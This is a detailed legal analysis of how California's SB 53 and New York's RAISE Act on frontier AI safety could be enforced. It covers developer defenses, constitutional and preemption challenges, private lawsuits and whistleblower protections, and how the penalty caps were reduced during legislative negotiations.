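A developer accused of breaking its framework would probably begin its defense with the framework's wording. If a company wrote that it "may consider" outside testing for its most capable models, then released one without any, it could say that it considered testing and decided against it. A promise to "complete outside testing before release" would make that defense much harder.

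The framework has to be a "compliant document", so the attorney general could sue over the document itself if it is too vague to describe how the company applies safeguards or decides on releases. That claim is stronger in New York, where the description must be "in detail". In California, a company could reply that describing how it "approaches" a subject can include explaining that it decides case by case.

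A developer could also defend itself by pointing to a revised framework. Both states give a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework. A company might drop a testing promise on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new framework four weeks later. It would argue that the revised framework was already in force on Tuesday and that it complied with it. The state would answer that the law requires developers to follow their published framework, and that only the old one was public on Tuesday. The state's reading seems better, since otherwise a company could excuse almost any breach after the fact, but the text of the laws doesn't directly address the problem.

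Good faith can excuse a false statement only if the statement was also reasonable. Courts usually expect whoever relies on an exception to prove that it applies, so the developer would probably have to disclose test results and internal messages to show what its executives knew and how they checked the claim. If it argued that its lawyers had approved the statement, it might have to disclose their advice too. The defense would work best for a company that kept careful records and made an honest scientific mistake, such as relying on a reputable test that was later found to miss a dangerous capability.

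Compliance with a federal standard can excuse even less, because the defense covers only incident reporting. It doesn't protect a developer that broke its framework or lied about a model's risks. Before a developer can use the defense, OES or DFS must designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document by rule, and the developer must declare that it intends to comply with the designated standard. New York also requires the developer to send DFS a copy of each federal incident report when it sends the original to the federal government.

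SB 53 has one more exception, for cases where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A company that builds models for the military might say that secrecy terms prevented it from publishing a risk assessment. The word "strictly" suggests that the company would have to show it could not obey both the contract and the statute. That could be hard, because SB 53 already allows redactions for national security.

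### The First Amendment

The US Constitution's First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A developer could argue that California and New York are forcing it to publish its views on catastrophic risk.

xAI is testing a similar argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. It sued Bonta in December 2025, arguing that the law compels its speech and destroys its trade secrets, which are "valuable precisely because they are not public", in a line quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A federal district judge refused to block the law during the case. California then asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to uphold that decision, and argued that transparency served "an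 important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The appeal judges heard arguments on November 18, 2026, and had published no decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

xAI's trade-secret argument would be harder to make against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets and keeps incident reports confidential. The speech argument might be easier, because courts give states more freedom to make businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts than to make them give opinions. A list of data sources is mostly fact, while a company's assessment of whether its model could help someone build a weapon involves a good deal of judgment.

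Developers would also cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. California would respond that SB 53 concerns the safety of a company's own product, not a political controversy. It could add that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as legislators noted in the act.

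Both sides could cite a more recent decision, the Ninth Circuit's November 9, 2026 ruling on California's climate disclosure laws, which business groups had challenged under the First Amendment. The court allowed the state to require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. It temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and the financial risks that climate change poses to a company. If the judges were mainly distinguishing measured facts from predictions, SB 53's risk assessments look more like the requirements they blocked.

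A developer that won this argument might still owe a penalty. SB 53's provisions are severable, so a court can strike down one and leave the others in force. The ban on false statements doesn't compel anyone to speak, and requiring a confidential incident report to a state agency is less objectionable than requiring a public statement of opinion. The framework duty is the most vulnerable, because a developer can't be penalized for breaking a framework that the state had no right to demand.

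### Federal law

Under the doctrine of preemption, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. But a developer would need to identify a federal law that preempts it, and Congress has not passed a general ban on state AI regulation. It dropped a proposed ten-year ban in July 2025. That November, Bonta joined a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general in opposing another attempt, this time in a defense bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

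In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would affect both acts more directly. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft has not become law, but if it did, the ban would probably prevent either attorney general from seeking these penalties while it lasted.

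President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directing the Justice Department to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The department set up its AI Litigation Task Force the following month. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

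The order doesn't cancel any state law, so a developer couldn't defeat a penalty just by citing the order. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a valid federal rule. The FCC's authority is also in doubt. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general told the agency in December 2025 that it has no power to regulate information services such as AI, and so can't displace state AI laws.

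A legal commentary on Mondaq from the same month predicted that federal lawyers would attack the RAISE Act as compelled speech and as a burden on interstate commerce. The commerce argument is that a developer can't easily run one safety program for New York and another for everyone else, so New York would in effect be regulating the whole country. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California pork rule that mostly affected farmers in other states. A company can also meet most of both AI laws with one framework because they are similar, which helps the states.

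News coverage through early December 2026 suggests that neither the task force nor any developer has sued to challenge SB 53 or the RAISE Act, although a recent or little-noticed filing is possible. Instead of suing first, a developer could comply for now and raise the same constitutional objections if an attorney general ever seeks a penalty.

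## Can anyone other than the attorney general sue?

If an attorney general decides not to bring a case, nobody else can collect the million-dollar penalties. Employees, customers, injured people and investors may still be able to sue over the same conduct under other laws, but they would mostly win other remedies. Their chances depend partly on a difference in wording between the two acts.

### What each act rules out

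Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), nothing in the RAISE Act may be read to "establish, authorize or create a private right of action". The limit in California's SB 53 is narrower. Only the attorney general may recover the civil penalty, but the penalty clause doesn't mention private suits for damages or injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something).

A California plaintiff would have only a weak argument that this silence leaves room to sue directly under SB 53. California courts find a private right of action in a silent statute only if the legislature evidently intended one. The state's supreme court applied that rule in *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), when it refused to let a card dealer sue under a law on tips. SB 53 expressly lets employees sue over retaliation, so the legislature could easily have given other people the same right.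 The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* also concludes that only whistleblowers have a private right of action.

The wording matters more when a plaintiff sues under a different law and uses the AI statute to show the developer did something wrong. A developer can readily object to this based on New York's sentence, but California's gives it much less basis to object. Neither act abolishes claims that already existed.

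New York's law lets a developer blame "another person, entity, or factor" for a harm, but this clause has little use in most penalty cases because they don't depend on harm. It makes more sense if legislators expected injured people to sue for damages under ordinary law. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer could blame the criminal, the hospital's weak security or both. The clause preserves that argument, but a jury could still reject it.

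Private plaintiffs have four main routes:

| Who sues | What they must show | What they could win |
|---|---|---|
| An employee, under California's Labor Code | A protected report contributed to the employer's retaliation | An injunction, attorney's fees and probably damages |
| A customer, under the UCL | An unlawful practice cost the customer money or property | A refund and an injunction |
| An injured person, for negligence | The developer's carelessness caused the injury | Damages, with no cap in either AI law |
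| An investor, for securities fraud | A knowing or reckless falsehood caused a loss on an investment | Damages |

All four rest on established law, but no appeals court appears to have applied any of them to a violation of SB 53, and the RAISE Act isn't yet in force.

### Employees who face retaliation

SB 53's special whistleblower protection applies only to "covered employees", those who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group Institute for Law & AI, finds the definition unclear. It could be read broadly to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly to include only part of a company's safety team.

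Other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower statute. They benefit from the same burden of proof, which Kruger set out for the California Supreme Court in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* But the general statute doesn't protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection.

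Contractors generally have no protection under either California law, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior. According to the Institute for Law & AI, New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of a danger to public health or safety even if no one has broken a law. Some workers may therefore be better protected if they report a problem in New York.

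A covered employee can win a temporary injunction by showing reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage colleagues from speaking up, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. A fired safety researcher could therefore ask for the job back while the lawsuit continues.

Lawyers disagree about whether whistleblowers can recover damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes SB 53 for lacking compensatory and punitive damages. Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's alert for employers, says that covered employees may pursue damages for any harm they suffer. The second view seems better because SB 53 adds its remedies to those that other state laws already provide. The state can also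 fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, a sum that the Institute for Law & AI considers too small to deter a large developer.

A retaliation suit compensates the employee but doesn't make the company publish a missing report or run a skipped test. It could still help the attorney general, because the company might have to produce internal messages about the violation the employee reported.

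### Customers and California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits any "unlawful" business practice, so a plaintiff can "borrow" a violation of another statute and sue over it under the UCL. In 1998, the California Supreme Court allowed a private group to sue a grocery chain under the UCL for allegedly selling cigarettes to minors, even though only prosecutors could enforce the criminal statute that banned those sales.

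The California Supreme Court went further in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013). Customers accused the bank of breaking the federal Truth in Savings Act, which regulates what banks tell depositors. Congress had let customers sue for damages under that act but later repealed the provision. The bank argued that the repeal ruled out private enforcement by any route. The court disagreed, because Congress had kept a clause that preserved consistent state laws. It held that the customers were enforcing the UCL and using the federal act only to define what was unlawful. To block such a claim, another statute must "actually 'bar' the action or clearly permit the conduct".

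SB 53 appears to pass that test because it has its own clause preserving existing remedies and reserves only the civil penalty for the attorney general. Private UCL plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties anyway. But the law firm Seyfarth reads *Rose* and a companion case as accepting that legislators can block borrowing if they specifically intend to prevent private enforcement. On that reading, the plaintiffs won under exceptions to the rule. A developer would argue that the words "only by the Attorney General" show such an intent, but it would have trouble explaining why legislators applied those words to the penalty alone.

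A private plaintiff would probably find it harder to prove a financial loss. Proposition 64, which California voters passed in 2004, requires a private plaintiff to have "lost money or property as a result of" the unfair practice. The California Supreme Court interpreted this requirement fairly generously in *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), a case about locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." that allegedly contained foreign parts. It held that buyers who relied on the label, and would not have bought the locks without it, had lost money.

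A chatbot subscriber could make a similar claim if they paid because of a false statement they read in a transparency report. Someone who used the free version, or who subscribed without seeing the statement, would have a much weaker case. In *Mayron v. Google LLC* (2020), excerpted by the legal research service Alexi, a California appeals court stressed that the unlawful practice must have caused the plaintiff to lose money.

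A subscriber who won would get back some or all of the money they paid, perhaps only the amount that the false statement added to the price. If 100,000 subscribers in a class action each recovered $10, the developer would owe $1 million, the same as SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. The UCL doesn't provide for attorney's fees, but another California statute sometimes allows them in cases that benefit the public.

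These subscribers might not need SB 53. The UCL separately bans "fraudulent" practices, and SB 53's good-faith exception probably wouldn't protect a developer from a claim under that ban. Borrowing SB 53 would matter most for violations that deceived nobody, such as filing an incident report late, but those are also the least likely to have cost a customer any money.

### Local prosecutors

District attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities can also sue under the UCL, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17204*, and they don't have to show that they lost money. They can seek the UCL's own, much smaller civil penalties. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (June 2020), a district attorney's suit against a drug company, the California Supreme Court confirmed that local prosecutors can pursue UCL violations across the state. The San Francisco City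 Attorney welcomed the ruling in *Decision allows local prosecutors to continue enforcing CA's unfair business competition law* (2020) and described local prosecutors as a "force multiplier".

A district attorney who can't seek SB 53's penalty might therefore base a UCL case on the same violation, as the attorney general can. A developer would object that legislators wanted one enforcer for a technical law, and could point out that SB 53 overrides new city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. But that provision covers rules local governments adopt, not lawsuits their prosecutors bring under state law. The prosecutor has the better textual argument, though a court might see many local cases as a way around the attorney general's exclusive role.

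### Customers in New York

New York's courts have been less willing to allow borrowing. *Schlessinger v Valspar Corp* (Read, 2013), a decision of the state's highest court, concerned furniture protection plans that the seller could cancel, refunding the price, if the store closed. The court assumed that this term broke a state law. Two customers sued for breach of contract and under section 349 of the General Business Law, which lets people sue over deceptive practices, but lost on both claims. The court would not create a private remedy indirectly because legislators had left enforcement to public officials, and it added that breaking the law is not in itself deceptive.

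The court relied on an earlier case, *Kerusa*, in which a condominium buyer sued for fraud over information missing from documents that the state required. The buyer lost because the alleged duty to disclose came entirely from a statute that private citizens couldn't enforce. A customer who complained only that a developer had left something out of a transparency report would face the same objection, and New York's express clause on private suits strengthens that objection.

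A New York customer whom a developer misled could still sue under the state's General Business Law, without relying on the RAISE Act. Section 349 provides actual damages or $50, whichever is greater. For false advertising, the minimum is $500, and a court can increase the award to as much as three times the actual damages, up to a limit, according to *N.Y. General Business Law Section 350-E* on Public.Law.

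### Injured people and negligence

If a model contributed to someone's injury, that person could sue its developer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care and causing harm as a result. SB 53 and the RAISE Act could help show what reasonable care required. Under California's Evidence Code, courts presume negligence if the defendant broke a law, the violation caused the injury, the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belonged to the group it was meant to protect. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption. New York courts can also treat a statutory violation as negligence or as evidence of it, depending on the statute.

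Suppose a developer promises in its framework to block requests for help with nerve agents but releases a model without the block, and an attacker uses the model to poison 60 people. The victims could argue that the broken promise violated SB 53 and led to the very harm the law addresses. They would still have to prove that the attacker would have failed without the model. If the developer's only violation were a late incident report, the connection to the harm would be much weaker, because a report filed after the attack could not have prevented it. The delay could matter if a prompt warning would have prevented a second attack.

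These plaintiffs could cite legislative findings in both states as a sign that legislators expected developers to do more than publish documents. The California Legislature wrote that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, and the New York State Senate included almost the same finding in its amendment. A developer would answer that legislators declared their intent "to create more transparency" in the same sentence, and that a finding creates no duty. The finding alone can't support a claim, but a court could consider it when deciding what a reasonable company should have foreseen.

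A jury might also treat the framework as evidence of what reasonable care requires, because it shows which precautions the company considered necessary. New York's highest court limited this argument in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), holding that breaking an internal rule isn't evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. A developer with a cautious framework could therefore argue that it had promised more than the law required.

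### Investors

Investors may lose money if a company's share price falls after a false safety claim is exposed. The AI laws don't count this loss as property damage, but that exclusion applies only within those laws, so it doesn't block a securities fraud suit.

An investor would normally sue under federal securities law. A UCL claim is doubtful because a California appeal court has held that the UCL doesn't cover securities transactions. The California Supreme Court mentioned that ruling in *Rose* without deciding whether it was correct. Under the federal antifraud rule, the investor must show that the falsehood was important, that the company knew it was false or acted recklessly, and that the falsehood caused the loss. In class actions over widely traded shares, courts can presume that investors relied on public information because the market price reflects it. Investors in a privately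 held AI company usually can't use that presumption.

Frameworks and transparency reports would give these plaintiffs more statements to compare with a company's conduct. A false claim about one model could greatly affect the value of a company that sells little besides AI, but it might have little effect on the value of Alphabet, which has large businesses in other areas.

Shareholders could also sue directors on the company's behalf for ignoring serious warnings. The internal whistleblower reports that directors receive under SB 53 might provide evidence. Such suits are hard to win because shareholders must generally prove that the directors acted in bad faith under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Any damages go to the company.

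### The argument over private suits

Supporters of private suits argue that public officials may not act. In the furniture case, where the statute provided a penalty of at most $300, Judge Robert Smith wrote in his partial dissent that if only the attorney general could act, merchants would be "free to violate the statute as long as the Attorney General does not sue". He was defending the customers' contract claim, not a general right to damages, but the same concern applies to AI developers. An elected attorney general has few specialist lawyers and may hesitate to sue a major employer or an industry that the governor wants to attract. Private suits can also compensate the people who were harmed. Consumer Attorneys of California, the National Consumer Law Center and the city attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles all supported the customers in *Rose*.

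The US and California Chambers of Commerce supported the bank. Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates for limited government, criticized the court in *California's ever-expanding Unfair Competition Law* for giving plaintiffs a claim that many lawyers had thought unavailable. Opponents can also point to Proposition 64, which California voters passed after "high-profile abuses" of the UCL, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2011). In *Kwikset*, the California Supreme Court said one purpose of Proposition 64 was to stop "shakedown lawsuits" by people who had never done business with the company they sued.

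Two further objections to private lawsuits apply especially to these AI laws. Judges and juries in different counties could disagree about what a company's promise of "outside testing" means, while a single enforcer can take a consistent position. And because developers write their own frameworks, each specific promise could be grounds for a lawsuit. Their lawyers would have a stronger reason to make the promises vague, so the public could learn less.

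Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, supports both sides. It requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, and people can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. In 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue the amusement park company Six Flags over her son's thumbprint without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a class action over face recognition, and about 1.6 million people received roughly $400 each. A state office probably could not win that much for so many residents through penalties capped at $1 million.

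The same law also led to the kind of claim that opponents fear. In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court held that the restaurant chain White Castle could violate the law each time an employee scanned a finger. The company estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. Illinois legislators amended the law the following year to limit each person to one recovery for repeated scans. In Texas, by contrast, only the attorney general can enforce a similar law from 2009. The state did not bring its first case under it until 2022, but Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to pay $1.4 billion to settle that case.

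Illinois's model would be difficult to copy for SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A fingerprint belongs to one person, who is the obvious plaintiff, while a missing transparency report affects everyone slightly. Legislators would have to let almost anyone sue or require an injury that few people could prove. The federal Clean Water Act offers a compromise. Citizens affected by pollution can sue the polluter after giving the government 60 days' notice, unless the government is diligently pursuing a case in court. Any civil penalty goes to the US Treasury, but the citizens can recover their legal costs. A similar rule for frontier AI would let people sue when an attorney general doesn't act, without offering them a large payout for a missing document.

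## How did California arrive at $1 million?

In 2024, California legislators passed a bill that allowed penalties of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Its author, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, also wrote SB 53. In July 2025, legislators agreed to a top penalty of $10 million for SB 53. They lowered the cap to $1 million in September, less than a month before Governor Newsom signed the bill.

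### SB 1047 and the cost of computing power

Wiener introduced the earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It mainly covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, using computing power that cost over $100 million. The bill would have imposed two duties on developers that SB 53 does not. They would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

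The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the penalty for any later violation at 30%. Courts would have calculated that cost from average cloud computing prices at the time of training, so a developer that owned its chips could not have lowered the cap by showing that its own computing was cheaper.

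For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. For one trained with $1 billion, they would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53's cap is $1 million regardless of the model's cost.

The bill's formula originally used the cost of developing the model, excluding labor. The California Legislature's June 5, 2024 text replaced that with the cost of computing power, which is easier for an outsider to estimate. Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) still described the older formula, probably by oversight, since the final text uses computing power.

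A more important change narrowed which violations carried the penalty. In June, any violation could lead to one, so a developer that reported an incident late risked 10% of its computing cost even if nobody was hurt. By August, the penalty applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The committee's analysis had recorded Wiener's promise to keep working on the enforcement provisions but did not mention this change.

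The attorney general could also have asked a court for other remedies:

- an injunction
- monetary damages, including punitive damages
- attorney's fees
- any other relief the court considered appropriate

The June text had also let courts order a developer to delete a model or shut it down completely. Legislators removed those express powers, although a court might still have ordered something similar through an injunction. Companies that rented out large computing clusters faced fixed penalties of $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. Auditors faced the same penalties for some violations.

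Two further provisions would have made the penalties harder to avoid. One would have let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to escape liability. The other would have barred developers from using contracts to pass their liability on to customers. SB 53's short penalty clause includes neither provision.

### Newsom's veto

Both houses passed SB 1047 in late August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it the following month. By then 165 companies and organizations had registered opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

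In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models could prove just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules based on an empirical study of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. The Assembly privacy committee's July 2025 analysis of SB 53 quotes the message.

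Newsom did not object to the size of the penalties in his message, and even wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". The message therefore does not directly explain the much lower figure in SB 53.

The veto may have lowered the penalties indirectly. Afterward, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group's June 2025 report emphasized transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessment of models. Wiener based SB 53 on those recommendations and left out SB 1047's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Legislators might reasonably have thought that a disclosure law needed smaller penalties than a safety law, but the committee analyses do not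 give that reason.

### SB 53's changing penalties

SB 53 began as a much narrower bill. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in April 2025 would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and created a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It did not yet require developers to publish safety plans. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May.

On July 8, three weeks after the working group's final report, Wiener expanded the bill to require safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports. The new text provided for separate penalties for ordinary violations and "willful or reckless" ones, but left both amounts blank.

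Other parts of the text were also unsettled. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* pointed out that, starting in 2027, the attorney general could change the definition of a "large developer". The official who sought the penalties would therefore have had a say in who could owe them.

On July 16, with Wiener's agreement, the Assembly privacy committee filled in the penalties left blank in the bill. They depended on whether the developer knew about the violation and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

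| Date | Version | Maximum penalty | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | SB 1047, before the June amendments | 10% of development cost excluding labor, then 30% | Any violation |
| June 5, 2024 | SB 1047, amended | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Any violation |
| August 2024 | SB 1047, as passed and later vetoed | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
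| July 8, 2025 | SB 53, expanded | Two blanks | Any violation, with a separate amount for willful or reckless ones |
| July 16, 2025 | SB 53, committee amendments | $10,000 | An unknowing violation that created no serious danger |
| July 16, 2025 | SB 53, committee amendments | $100,000 | A knowing violation without serious danger, or an unknowing one with it |
| July 16, 2025 | SB 53, committee amendments | $1 million, then $10 million | A knowing violation that created serious danger |
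| September 5, 2025 | SB 53, final text | $1 million per violation | Any of the four failures in the penalty clause, according to severity |

The $10 million figure therefore applied only to a developer that knowingly created a serious danger more than once. It came from the July committee amendments, although the San Francisco Public Press describes it as part of the "original draft".

The committee did not explain how it chose the amounts. In its July analysis, it compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, which then had caps of $10 million and $30 million, so it may have taken its top figure from that bill. The committee tied most of its other July amendments to the working group's report, but not the penalties.

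The July version would also have given a developer 30 days from the attorney general's notice to correct a first unknowing and harmless violation without paying a penalty. Publishing a late document would have counted as a correction.

### When the single cap appeared

The tiers were gone by September 5. Legislators could have removed them in that day's amendments or in those of September 2. The Assembly floor analysis of the September 2 version still listed the penalty as "unspecified", but staff had copied that sentence from the July analysis, so it is weak evidence of the amount in the bill at the time.

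Wiener's own account suggests that the single cap was added on September 5, the later date. In a transcript published by CalMatters, he told fellow legislators, "We establish a penalty of $1 million per violation." He listed this alongside other revisions, including one that removed the attorney general's power to issue regulations. The bill still contained that power on September 2.

The best evidence of the reason is the same committee's September 11 analysis. It explains that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" and includes the reduction from $10 million to $1 million in a list of changes. They had also:

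- dropped the independent audits planned for 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
- added the good-faith exception for false statements
- made assessments of risk from internal use confidential

The lower cap was thus part of a larger compromise. The analysis does not show who asked for it or whether anyone traded it for another change.

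Some of the negotiations took place in private. In July, SB 53 went with about 260 other bills to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which privately decides which bills advance. The committee approved SB 53 with amendments on August 29 by a vote of 11–1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

The Appropriations Committee also considered what enforcement would cost. According to the Senate floor analysis, the attorney general's department expected to need $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that for eight staff and outside consultants. It told legislators that it could not absorb the cost without new funding. The maximum penalty for one violation would cover about half the projected annual cost, though part of the estimate was for handling incident reports, a job that legislators later gave to OES.

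The final bill passed the Assembly 59–7 and the Senate 29–8.

### Which penalties fell and which rose

The cut from $10 million to $1 million that the committee described applied only to the highest penalty. For most violations, the final cap was at least as high as July's.

| Type of violation | July cap | Final cap |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, without serious danger | $10,000, with a chance to fix the first one | $1 million |
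| Knowing without serious danger, or unknowing with it | $100,000 | $1 million |
| First knowing violation with serious danger | $1 million | $1 million |
| Later knowing violation with serious danger | $10 million | $1 million |

Suppose a developer innocently publishes three transparency reports late and puts no one in danger. Under the July tiers, it could have fixed the first violation without a penalty and owed at most $20,000 for the other two, compared with a maximum of $3 million for all three under the final text.

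If the developer knowingly conceals a dangerous capability in three successive models, its maximum penalty under the July version would have been $21 million, with $1 million for the first violation and $10 million for each of the other two. Under the final version, the maximum is again $3 million, assuming the court counts one violation per model.

The single cap makes the attorney general's job easier in one respect. Under the July tiers, the state could have sought $1 million only by proving that a developer acted knowingly and created a serious danger. The final text requires neither, so a prosecutor with a strong case about a false report but little evidence of what executives knew may be better off than under the July version.

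SB 1047's penalties for a harmful violation were at least ten times as high as SB 53's for any model that cost more than $100 million to train. But its August text had no such penalty for a developer that failed to publish its safety plan without causing harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, that developer could owe up to $1 million.

### Who asked for what

In July, industry groups' written requests were about when a penalty should apply. A trade coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 60 days to correct any violation. It wanted the state to pursue material failures and ignore "technical paperwork errors". It also argued that a false statement should break the law only if the developer made it intentionally, or at least recklessly. The coalition was responding to the July 8 text, which still left the penalty amounts blank.

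The coalition got only some of what it asked for. The good-faith exception is narrower than a requirement that the state prove intent. The 30-day correction period disappeared along with the tiers. The September versions also required developers to "comply with" their own frameworks, while the July text had required them only to write, implement and publish safety plans. The coalition had warned against binding developers to published safeguards when a better method might become available.

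The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill outright, arguing that vague definitions of risk could "unfairly penalize developers who are acting responsibly". The group did not discuss the penalty amount in its letter, and it criticized a $100 million computing-cost threshold from SB 1047 that was not in SB 53. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what industry thought about the September compromise.

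Anthropic is the only AI developer named in the committee's account of supporters and opponents. It was not on the July list of supporters but had joined them by September 11, after legislators narrowed the bill. The changes may have won its support, but the timing does not show that Anthropic asked for a lower penalty.

The July and September analyses list neither OpenAI nor Meta as a supporter or opponent. That does not mean they were neutral, because companies can lobby through trade associations or speak privately with legislators and the governor's staff.

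The bill's sponsors, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, supported stronger AI safety rules and remained sponsors after the penalty cap fell. In its supporting letter, the Secure AI Project described the bill as a "low-burden" system that mostly required large companies to continue what they already did voluntarily. Like the Chamber of Progress, the group did not mention the penalty amount.

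These records show that legislators lowered the top penalty as part of a response to the bill's opponents, but not that any particular company demanded $1 million or that the governor insisted on it.

### Was the lower figure justified?

The case for a modest cap is that SB 53 penalizes failures to disclose, which may not hurt anyone. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener emphasized that the bill creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. On this view, a penalty set as a share of training costs made sense for harmful violations under SB 1047 but would be excessive for a late document.

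Critics saw the lower cap as one of several concessions that weakened the law. The San Francisco Public Press reported it alongside the loss of other safety and liability provisions, and contrasted it with New York's penalties of up to $30 million. New York has since reduced those penalties.

The defense works well for missed deadlines but less well for deliberate deception. A developer that hides evidence that its model can help build a biological weapon has also broken a disclosure rule, and the consequences could be far worse than those of a late report. The July tiers treated the two cases very differently. If legislators had only wanted to avoid harsh penalties for paperwork mistakes, they could have kept both the $10,000 and $10 million tiers.

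## How did New York go from $30 million to $3 million?

New York's legislators also began with penalties tied to the cost of training AI models, then replaced them with fixed caps of $10 million and $30 million. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to cut both caps by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. The lower caps became law in March 2026.

| Date | Version | First violation | Each later violation | Status |
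|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 5, 2025 | Original Assembly bill | 5% of total training compute cost | 15% | Bill |
| June 3, 2025 | Amended Senate bill | $10 million | $30 million | Bill |
| June 12, 2025 | Final legislative text | $10 million | $30 million | Passed, awaiting the governor |
| December 2025 | Governor's proposed rewrite | $1 million | $1 million | Proposal |
| December 19, 2025 | Text that Hochul signed | $10 million | $30 million | Law |
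| December 19, 2025 | Changes agreed with legislators | $1 million | $3 million | Political agreement |
| March 27, 2026 | Chapter amendment | $1 million | $3 million | Law, effective January 1, 2027 |

### A share of training costs

Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Democrat, introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. Bores was inspired by SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed, according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025). The original text, on the New York State Senate's website, capped the penalty for a first violation at 5% of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and the penalty for a later violation at 15%.

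Those rates were half of SB 1047's, but they applied to the combined cost of all the developer's frontier models, while the California bill counted only one model. A developer with two equally expensive models would have faced the same caps under either bill. Bores's version also didn't require any harm, so a developer that had spent $1 billion on training could have faced a penalty of up to $50 million for a late document, or up to $150 million for a later violation.

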